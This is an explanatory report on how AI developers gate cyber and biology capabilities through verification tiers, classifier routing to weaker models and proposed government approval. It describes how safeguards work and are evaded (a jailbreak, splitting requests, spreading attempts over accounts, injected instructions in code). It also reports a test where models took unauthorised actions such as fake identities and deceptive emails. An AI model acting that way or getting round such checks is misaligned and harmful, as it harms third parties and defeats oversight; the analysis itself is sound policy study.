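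OpenAI's test used the kind of requests that Red exists for, which a hospital's security team may never make. It included little or nothing of what Blue is supposed to help with, such as studying captured malware or checking that a repair works, so it does not show that Blue is useless. A fair test of Blue would use those tasks, and OpenAI did not publish one with the announcement.

The test has other limits. OpenAI ran every model at its highest publicly available reasoning level, so the rates may differ at the cheaper settings that many customers use. It did not state how many requests the test contained or how it graded the answers. If there were 200 requests, standard Sol and Blue would differ by only one. The gap between 2% and 95% is far too large to be due to chance, though a completed request is not necessarily a correct one. A criminal with a stolen Red account would get the same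 95% completion rate, at least until OpenAI noticed.

In August, Red expanded what users were permitted to do more than it improved the model's skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploitation test, Sol with Blue did best within the usual limit of 300 steps. OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity, below Critical. Early customers still valued the specialised model. The chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps said it had finished in under a day work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of intermittent effort.

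That changed with GPT-6 Cyber in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same set-up. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. OpenAI rated the model Critical. Red now controls access to a model that is much more skilled as well as less likely to refuse, which makes a mistaken approval more harmful.

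### What Daybreak offers now

At the end of November 2026, access under Daybreak depended on both the tier and the model. "Fewer refusals" in the table means the model declines less security work than it would for an ordinary customer.

| Model | No Daybreak access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
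| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

After a customer is approved, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then turn it on for a given request. Employees who leave it off get the same refusals as everyone else. Keeping the permissive behaviour off by default limits the damage if an agent goes astray on an ordinary job. Customers may use Daybreak on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but may not pass it on to their own customers.

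Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps to log in. OpenAI then turns off password login and the usual email recovery for the account, so it warns that someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. OpenAI extended the deadline for existing users to get a key from 1 September to 1 October. Completing all these steps does not guarantee approval.

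The table fits OpenAI's April argument poorly. An independent researcher who passes every check gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on Astra or later models. Red is closed to individuals, with a few exceptions that are not open to application. GPT-6 Cyber goes first to a select group within Red, although Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI intends to extend it to all Red customers. With each more capable model, OpenAI has opened access to verified strangers later or on narrower terms.

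The published criteria are also less objective than the argument requires. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk and the intended use, which it could in principle reduce to rules. But it also considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This is much the same judgement that Anthropic made when it chose Glasswing's partners, and it favours Microsoft over the volunteer with the small library. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a Critical model calls for more caution than the models it had in April, but it would then be conceding that identity checks alone are not enough once the capability is dangerous enough.

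### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in 2026, from choosing partners itself towards accepting applications. Its Cyber Verification Program originally had one access tier and covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. In June, Anthropic said it planned to expand the programme and give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. The 6 October version has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The price has also fallen, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of what Glasswing's partners were due to pay for Mythos Preview.

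The tiers differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
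| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but slower under high demand | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, flooding a service until it fails, causing physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with stated malicious intent. It admits that its classifiers may still block some permitted work while it refines them.

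Anthropic's lowest tier uses the same model as its highest, but for a narrower range of tasks, while OpenAI's lowest tier gets older or less specialised models. Anthropic's approach gives small defenders the best available help with reading code and diagnosing attacks. It also relies more on classifiers, which have to distinguish checking a flaw from exploiting it when one very capable model can do both. OpenAI relies less on that distinction because a Blue customer's account can't reach GPT-6 Cyber.

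Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. For Defense Access, an organisation declares that its staff log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. (An API key is a string that lets a program use the model, so anyone who copies it can too.) From 15 December 2026, the second factor must resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access also requires a single company-wide login and centrally managed devices with malware protection. These controls mainly protect against outsiders who steal access, though the background checks screen the staff themselves.

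Every administrator of the organisation's account counts towards its seat limit, and if the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. For the upper two tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. This gives Anthropic a more definite group to hold responsible than it had under Glasswing, where the named party was a company such as Microsoft or Cisco.

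#### Two applicants

Suppose a woman in Lisbon earns her living from bug bounties, which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. She has a $20-a-month subscription, no employer and a good record. She applies as an individual through Anthropic's Verification Portal, where she describes her work and accepts the terms. She needs a physical passport or identity card, and a phone because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie to compare with the document. She can expect an answer in about two days. Once she is approved, access turns on automatically, although on the cheapest paid plan she has to buy usage credits to use Mythos.

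She can now ask Mythos 5.2 to examine a program and check whether a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic counts her bounty work as her own internal use if she does it independently and follows the bounty programme's rules. Her tier permits "validation", but "exploit development" requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. This could be awkward for her, since the most convincing proof that a flaw matters is often a program that exploits it. The same few lines of code could count as either validation or exploit development, and she will learn where the boundary lies when a classifier blocks her request.

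She might set up a company and apply again. A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single credential in its own name, and a one-woman firm could earn one that Anthropic accepts, such as a recent credit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. She would still need an Enterprise or API plan and all the security controls, including the background check, and Anthropic says the right evidence does not guarantee approval.

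Now take a firm of twelve people in Leeds that breaks into clients' networks for a fee and reports how it got in. It has no CVE credit or formal accreditation, so it has to supply four things instead:

- proof that it has been a registered business for at least a year;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security;
- a contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months, with confidential details removed.

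An administrator of the firm's account submits the application. Anthropic aims to review it in two weeks but warns that high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits. After approval, the firm creates a separate workspace for the testers and turns off API keys there.

The firm may then find that its approval covers only work on its own systems. Because its business is testing other people's systems, it needs a second approval for client work, which takes about another week.

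A bank with its own team of testers goes through a different check. It must show that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate for a recognised security standard or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, give the approximate headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and provide evidence of the team's skill, such as certificates, conference talks or a redacted report. Government teams supply nearly the same evidence about their testers but don't have to prove that they run a security programme.

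Most of this evidence is hard to fake quickly. Anthropic prefers records it can check with someone other than the applicant, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually is not enough. A criminal group could still register a company and wait a year. Having to do so makes fraud slower and more expensive and leaves a trail of names, but it would not stop a government willing to wait.

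#### The US government's part

Specialized Access is for teams that stage attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks banks use to transfer money to one another. Even an applicant that runs such a system must have authority to test it and must list the activities that Red Team Access does not allow. Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target date for a decision.

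The programme comes closest to hand-picking at this level. No applicant can predict the result from the published rules, because Anthropic does not explain what the government looks for or whether it can veto an application. A European grid operator might reasonably want to know both. There is a good argument for involving a government, since intelligence services may know that an apparently ordinary firm is a front. But an applicant they distrust for secret reasons is in much the same position as the bank that Anthropic left off its private list.

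### Verified access for biologists

Both companies run separate programmes for the life sciences. Anthropic's cyber programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester approved for its highest tier still faces the ordinary safeguards when asking about dangerous viruses.

OpenAI's life science programme is much less open than Daybreak. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* described it as available to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They request an application through their account representative, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to apply. OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety controls (precautions against laboratory accidents and infections), its security and the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with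 weapons and other acute risks. It concedes that its standard safeguards hinder some researchers with beneficial aims.

Anthropic took longer to offer biologists its strongest models. In late August it was still blocking professional biology and drug-development requests on its public Fable models, and researchers in biology and chemistry could use only the less capable Opus class. It was building an access programme for Mythos with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program and, if approved, use Mythos 5.2.

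For some work, the safeguards probably matter more than the model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 79.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A biologist blocked by the safeguards would therefore get most of the benefit of Mythos 5.2 by having them relaxed on Opus 5.5.

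Neither company explains in these descriptions how it checks biosafety. OpenAI says it considers biosafety controls, but it does not name a standard that laboratories must meet or say whether anyone visits them. In its summary of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says only that it vets the organisations. The cyber programme is noticeably more specific, since a firm can read in advance exactly which certificate or test report it needs.

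The difference may partly reflect the subject. In cybersecurity, a developer can ask whether a system's owner has agreed to a test, and that consent makes legitimate what would otherwise be an attack. No one can consent on behalf of the people an engineered virus might infect. The nearest substitute is an institution that reviews its researchers' experiments and can stop them. That would explain why OpenAI deals with institutions, although this approach excludes competent people who work elsewhere. Good biosafety is also weak evidence that a model's answers will stay inside the institution, since a researcher can carry a written protocol out of the building.

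Proposals for managed access to biological AI tools extend the same approach to more specialised software, such as programs that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. Users would get access to a risky tool only after their identity, institution and purpose had been checked. But academic groups often publish the weights of such tools, and someone who downloads a tool has no account to verify or close. The groups would first have to keep the weights private and run the tools on their own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this, and have staff to review applicants. A small university laboratory may have neither the money nor the desire to do the same, so a service shared by several laboratories is more plausible than a separate one for each.

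### What a verified name is worth

A passport and a selfie give the developer good evidence of who opened an account, and a physical key makes it likely that the same person is using it later. Company records and certificates show that an organisation exists and does security work. Together, these checks make people accountable, because the developer can give the police a name if someone uses the model for a crime, and can close the account knowing that a new email address won't be enough to open another. Someone who expects those consequences may decide to use a different tool, so verification can deter misuse without anyone having to detect it.

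In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. Identity checks establish only the first. For the other two, both companies rely heavily on what customers declare. The bank with its own testers confirms that someone approves each test, but Anthropic does not ask for each approval before the model starts work. A false declaration gives the developer grounds to end the contract, but that does not protect the owner of a system the customer attacks in the meantime.

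OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that a researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This addresses the danger that an agent with permission to test one server will move on to others without permission. But a dishonest researcher can list a stranger's server as his own, and a model that stays within that scope will attack it.

Intent is harder still to verify, because it can change after approval. A tester with excellent references may lose his job, run up debts or take a bribe while his documents remain genuine. Anthropic's ban on requests that state a malicious intent will catch careless people and those testing the limits, but anyone who has made the effort to pass verification will know not to state one.

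## The case for general release with dangerous requests sent to a weaker model

Most people who want a stronger model want it for work such as spreadsheets, contracts or web pages, and a developer gains little by checking their identities first. Supporters of general release would screen requests instead. They argue that nearly all uses of a strong model are harmless, and that the dangerous ones fall within a few subjects that software can recognise. They conclude that the developer should release the model to everyone and withhold it only when one of those subjects comes up.

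Under this approach, nobody has to decide which organisations deserve access or predict whether a seemingly trustworthy applicant will later become dishonest. If a harmless request is sent to the weaker model by mistake, usually the only result is that one user gets a worse answer. But the developer can't easily remove the dangerous ability from the stronger model, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. It can only stop the model from using that ability on request. The case for general release therefore depends on software that detects dangerous requests, including disguised ones.

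Anthropic acted on this argument when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and that the safeguards might also catch some legitimate scientific and security work.

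### One request through Claude Fable 5

Suppose a volunteer who maintains a small image library suspects that a malformed picture can crash it. She pastes some code into the Claude app and asks Fable 5 for a program that exploits the flaw, so she can confirm it is real.

While Fable 5 processes her message, a detector called a probe examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second detector, a language model that Anthropic trained to recognise misuse. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Checking in two stages presumably saves money, since most conversations never reach the second detector. Anthropic trained that detector on harmful exchanges and on attacks from its automated testers, and gave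 extra weight to long tasks in which a model takes many steps by itself.

The maintainer's request is dual-use, so the system stops Fable 5 from answering and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. The app tells her which model answered. She still may not get her program, because Opus 4.8 also had cyber safeguards, and Anthropic recommended it for dual-use security work only together with the Cyber Verification Program.

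When a company uses Fable 5 through the API, the API does not send blocked requests to another model by default. It returns a category of refusal, and the company's own software has to handle any retry with another model. The company can also opt in to automatic fallback.

The classifiers look for four subjects: cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; distillation, which means training a rival model on a stronger model's answers; and work that would speed up other companies' development of frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models. Fallback makes distillation less effective because the copier can learn only from Opus's answers.

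At launch, Anthropic secretly made Fable 5's answers on the fourth subject less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or slightly changing its weights. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and reports that Anthropic undid it within 48 hours. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticises the secrecy. Flagged requests on this subject now go to an Opus model and customers are told, as on the other subjects. Few people were affected, but the objection to secrecy is a good one. Customers who know that Opus answered can discount the answer or go elsewhere, but if the developer sometimes weakens answers in secret, any customer who gets a bad one has to wonder whether it was deliberate.

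### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, and Anthropic can lift the safeguards for vetted users one subject at a time. Glasswing's partners got the model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep the cyber ones. The company therefore needs to train only one model and can admit a new kind of customer without retraining it.

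The drawback is that the public model has all the capabilities of Mythos, the restricted model, with safeguards limiting access to the dangerous ones. A user who gets past the classifiers is therefore using Mythos. The classifiers also offer no protection if someone steals the weights, and Anthropic acknowledges that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities.

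Anthropic says it uses fallback because an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. For safety, it matters more that Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so an attacker who receives its answer gets only what he could have had before. This works only if the two models are far apart in the dangerous skill, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were in exploiting flaws. Anthropic gave each model 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of them and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

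The switch to the weaker model can come many turns into a task. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Some of those turns may have been harmless preparation, such as reading the code, but the strong model handled all of them, and it also handled the three attempts that were never flagged. Anthropic says nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in its cyber evaluations. Testers who did try had found no universal jailbreak by the launch, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

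The arrangement seems to have worked as intended for most customers. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions the model performed about as well as Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with fallback switched on, scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on a general ability index from Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm.

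The 95% is an average over all users, however, and programmers set off cyber classifiers more often than people planning a holiday. Digital Applied (2026) says that, according to the system card, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, fell back to Opus partway through.

### The safety margin

Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to answer neither clearly dangerous cybersecurity requests, such as chaining several exploits together, nor requests that could serve defence or attack, such as searching for vulnerabilities. A safety margin extended this restriction to some safer requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and that the company accepted the extra false alarms so that it could offer the rest of the model to everyone.

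A wide margin also gives the developer some protection when a jailbreak works. Many jailbreaks unblock one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour is likely to be something harmless that the classifier was blocking as a precaution. Anthropic gives an example from June, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos. That seems right about the uplift, but Anthropic's own scheme classes searching for vulnerabilities as ambiguous rather than probably harmless, so the researchers may have got slightly past the margin.

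Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When Fable 5 returned in July after the interruption caused by export controls, users complained that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm soon found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A programmer whose task is rerouted still gets the weaker model's work, even though Fable 5 itself has not changed.

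### Why Fable 5 would hardly discuss biology

In biology, Anthropic at first set the margin so wide that it covered almost the whole subject. With earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company no longer trusted this to be enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers doing advanced research and partly because the models had become better at real scientific tasks.

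Anthropic illustrated the second concern with a test on virus shells. Gene therapies often use the adeno-associated virus, or AAV, to carry genes into a patient's cells. Scientists alter the virus's protein shell to improve it, but some alterations prevent the shell from assembling properly. Dyno Therapeutics had unpublished measurements of which altered shells worked. Anthropic gave its models the sequence of the natural shell and asked them to predict how likely each altered version was to assemble and package its genetic cargo.

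Each model had 24 hours, one powerful processor, two million tokens and no internet access. It could submit its predictions only once and had no results for the shells in the test. Anthropic scored how reliably it ranked working shells above failed ones, and ran eight attempts in each of five set-ups:

- the model had nothing but its own reasoning;
- the model could also use ESM-2, an existing AI system for analysing protein sequences;
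- the model had to train a system of that kind itself, using public data on AAV shells;
- the model had to train one using a general protein database;
- the model had to train one using both sources.

Mythos 5 had the highest median score in all five set-ups. Using reasoning alone, it beat ESM-2, which Anthropic took as a promising sign for gene therapy and a warning about the design of dangerous viruses. But every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had also beaten ESM-2, so this doesn't explain why Fable 5 needed much broader restrictions than the Opus model that would answer in its place. The results with public AAV data offer a better reason. The data came from a different type of AAV and could mislead a model that relied on it too heavily. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse when they had the data, Mythos Preview did slightly worse, and Mythos 5 did about as well as without it. Anthropic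 interprets this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

Succeeding on the test is still far from designing a weapon. Assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and Anthropic calls success necessary but not sufficient for predicting what a new shell will do. The test also had no human scores for comparison.

A planning exercise gave Anthropic more cause for concern. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one, on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six pairs are too few to rule out luck, but one would expect this result if the model could substitute for rare expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still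 below its threshold for helping people create new kinds of biological weapon, but admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Harmless and harmful biology are also hard to tell apart. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. The company therefore released the model first, so that programmers and lawyers could use it while biologists waited.

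By August it had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted content from restricted content. It asked outside and internal experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday questions about health and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. This was better than simply moving the boundary, because the new classifier could distinguish cases that the old one had treated alike.

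### Five hundred flags for one attacker

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. If 100 of a million sessions were malicious, a classifier that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag about 50,000 harmless sessions. That hypothetical 5% rate is near the upper limit that Anthropic reported for all flags on Fable 5 at launch.

The other 999,900 sessions produce 49,995 false alarms. With the 99 correct flags, that makes 50,094 flags, of which about one in 500 is correct. If the developer cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% without missing any more attackers, still only about one flag in 50 would be correct.

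A developer that closed an account after every flag would lock out about 500 innocent customers for each attacker. Giving everyone flagged a weaker answer does much less harm, which is the best argument for fallback over harsher responses. The same ratio makes a single flag very poor evidence that the user meant to do anything wrong.

The one malicious session that gets through is more worrying than it looks, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk could be higher, since a trick that works once may work again. An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look harmless, and a classifier that checks one request at a time may pass them all.

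A developer can deal with persistent attackers by routing accounts instead of individual requests. After 100 sessions in the invented example, the attacker has about 99 flags and a typical honest user has about five. That difference is much better evidence than a single flag, and the developer could act on it by sending everything from the suspicious account to a weaker model until its owner passes an identity check.

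But few security professionals or virologists are typical users. A penetration tester might set off the classifier nearly every day, so her account would look much like an attacker's. Routing by request would still let her use the strong model for ordinary work such as writing invoices, whereas routing by account could block her from using it at all. A careful attacker can also avoid being flagged by spreading his attempts over many accounts. Routing by account makes more sense when the developer already knows something about the account's owner, as OpenAI does when it decides which models a Daybreak customer can use.

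Besides checking each request and sending dangerous ones to a weaker model, Anthropic looks for attacks that run across many requests. This is partly why it applied its 30-day data retention to the public model too, from the launch of Fable 5. For customers with zero data retention, a classifier still checks each request, but Anthropic keeps no records to search for patterns across them.

### When the weaker model gets stronger

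A fallback model has to be weak enough to be safe but still useful, and developers keep improving the models they might use as fallbacks. Anthropic released Opus 5 with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. The one exception was that anyone could use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software, because attackers use those searches more often.

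The same rule applied to Fable 5.1 from 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use it to find vulnerabilities, but requests for exploits, break-in tests and scans of compiled programs still go to an Opus model. The maintainer of the image library could now use Fable itself to confirm that her code has a flaw, but not to write the exploit.

Anthropic's earlier results support drawing the boundary there. When it gave models a description of a known flaw and asked them to reproduce it, Mythos 5 succeeded in 83.8% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%, a much smaller gap than in the Firefox test of writing exploits. Letting the public use Fable to find flaws therefore adds much less new attacking ability than letting them use it to write exploits as well. However, someone can still find a flaw with Fable and use another developer's model to write the exploit. The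 distinction between source code and compiled programs also doesn't hold back attacks on open-source programs, because anyone can read their source code.

In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, flagged biology tasks went to Opus 5, but flagged cyber tasks still went to the older Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 had become good enough at hacking to need safeguards like Fable's. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 in every cyber evaluation the card covers. Opus models could no longer be assumed to be weak at cyber, and Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin.

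The same arrangement continues with the November models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On one test of cyber skills, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards. In June, the restricted model was far enough ahead of the newest Opus for fallback to remove most of the danger, but a gap of about nine points is too small for that. Anthropic can answer flagged requests with an older model, but then users lose more from each false alarm as the best models improve. Or it can use a recent model and rely on that model's own classifiers, which may well reject the request too.

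Fallback can also send a harmless task to a model that is easier to attack. paddo reads Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 as showing that every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If that is right, the safeguard can leave honest users slightly less protected while the weaker model handles their tasks.

### Results without the model

Finished products that return only results are a more cautious version of the same idea. Anthropic argues that the risk is highest when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm, and much lower when the user can receive only a security alert or a repair.

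With Claude Security, the customer selects source code for Mythos to scan and receives a list of flaws, each with its type, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested repair. For help making a repair, the customer switches from Mythos to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which uses whichever models the customer's organisation already has. A person must approve every repair before it takes effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that Claude Security is open to all customers on the company's Enterprise plan, so an ordinary business can have Mythos check its code without passing the verification required for direct access.

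This protects against someone who wants to chat with Mythos about breaking into a bank, but less well against someone who only wants the list of flaws. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project, and scanning the copy would reveal flaws in the version everyone else is running. An attacker could then use the severity ratings to decide where to start. Restricting the scanner to paying businesses reduces the number of people who could try this and makes it easier for Anthropic to identify and pursue anyone who does.

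Anthropic is also building Mythos into other companies' security products, where the model does a fixed task in the background. A software repair tool, for example, might show suggested patches but have no text box for requesting an exploit. The user could still influence the model indirectly by hiding instructions in the code they submit. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended task.

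Security firms in the Cyber Verification Program need separate approval for each service or product that they offer to customers. Anthropic sorts these into three types:

| Type | What the customer can do | Can firms apply? | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Yes | Staff have direct access, and they may work for a dishonest client |
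| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Yes, for Defense Access with data retention on | Customers choose what material the model reads |
| Unconstrained product | Prompt the model, or use it in some other way that the stricter types exclude | Not yet | Customers could steer the model towards harm |

In a managed service, customers reach the model only through the firm's staff. If a customer asks for a test of a network that belongs to someone else, an employee can notice and refuse. This is probably the safest of the three arrangements, but the firm can serve only as many customers as its staff have time for. The firm must tell Anthropic how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer must sign off.

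A constrained product can serve far more people because no employee has to review each result, so Anthropic allows such products only for the defensive work in the lowest tier. Anthropic also requires data retention for them, although some firms can use the same models without retention for their own security. Under these rules, a firm could not sell automated break-in tests that customers run themselves.

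If a security firm gave its customers an unconstrained chat interface to Mythos, Anthropic would have vetted the firm but not the customers. One approval could give thousands of people access, and only the firm's own checks would keep out those Anthropic would have rejected.

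## The case for government approval of releases and customers

Partner programmes, verification and routing all leave the final decision with the company that sells the model. Supporters of government approval think a public authority should instead decide whether a developer may release a very dangerous model and, at least at first, who may use it. They argue that a developer earns money by releasing a model but bears only part of the loss if someone uses it to shut down a hospital. It also can't read the intelligence reports that might show who is preparing to misuse its products. And if its executives judge badly, the people who get hurt can't vote to replace them.

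Some invented figures show how a developer's incentives can differ from society's. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $10 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million of it, so an executive who goes by the company's accounts will approve the release. The release might still be right, because customers may gain far more than they pay, but the executive would approve it even if they didn't.

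On 16 September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. In the letter, published by the policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If that is right, voters and legislators cannot judge the companies' decisions even after they are made. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argues that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves.

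Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra. Supporters of approval can answer that the public's protection should not depend on which company reaches a capability first. Officials' own incentives are a harder problem for them. An official who allows a release will be blamed if the model is used in an attack, but hardly anyone will blame her for a flaw that went unfixed because defenders lacked the model. She may therefore be too cautious. She may also favor companies her superiors like. The argument is a good reason to have someone other than the seller decide, but only if rules also constrain that person.

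### Tester, gatekeeper and customer

Governments deal with these models as testers, gatekeepers and customers. A tester examines a model and tells the developer what it found, which requires access but no power to stop a release. A gatekeeper decides whether and when the developer may release the model, and sometimes to whom. A customer uses the model, perhaps to defend its own networks or break into someone else's.

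Testing is the least controversial government role, and in the United States much of it falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. But testing carries its own risks. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards turned off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sending deceptive emails, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

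The roles can also conflict. A government that both approves releases and buys models could withhold approval of a model until its developer accepts the army's terms. An intelligence agency that tests a model may find flaws it would rather exploit than have fixed.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

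The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was likely to qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get the model early. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access.

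Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", not at public release, as some press reports said. A developer that followed the whole procedure would show its model first to the government, then to partners chosen with the government's help, and then to the public. If the developer already planned a partner programme like Glasswing, the review could therefore delay defenders' access by a month.

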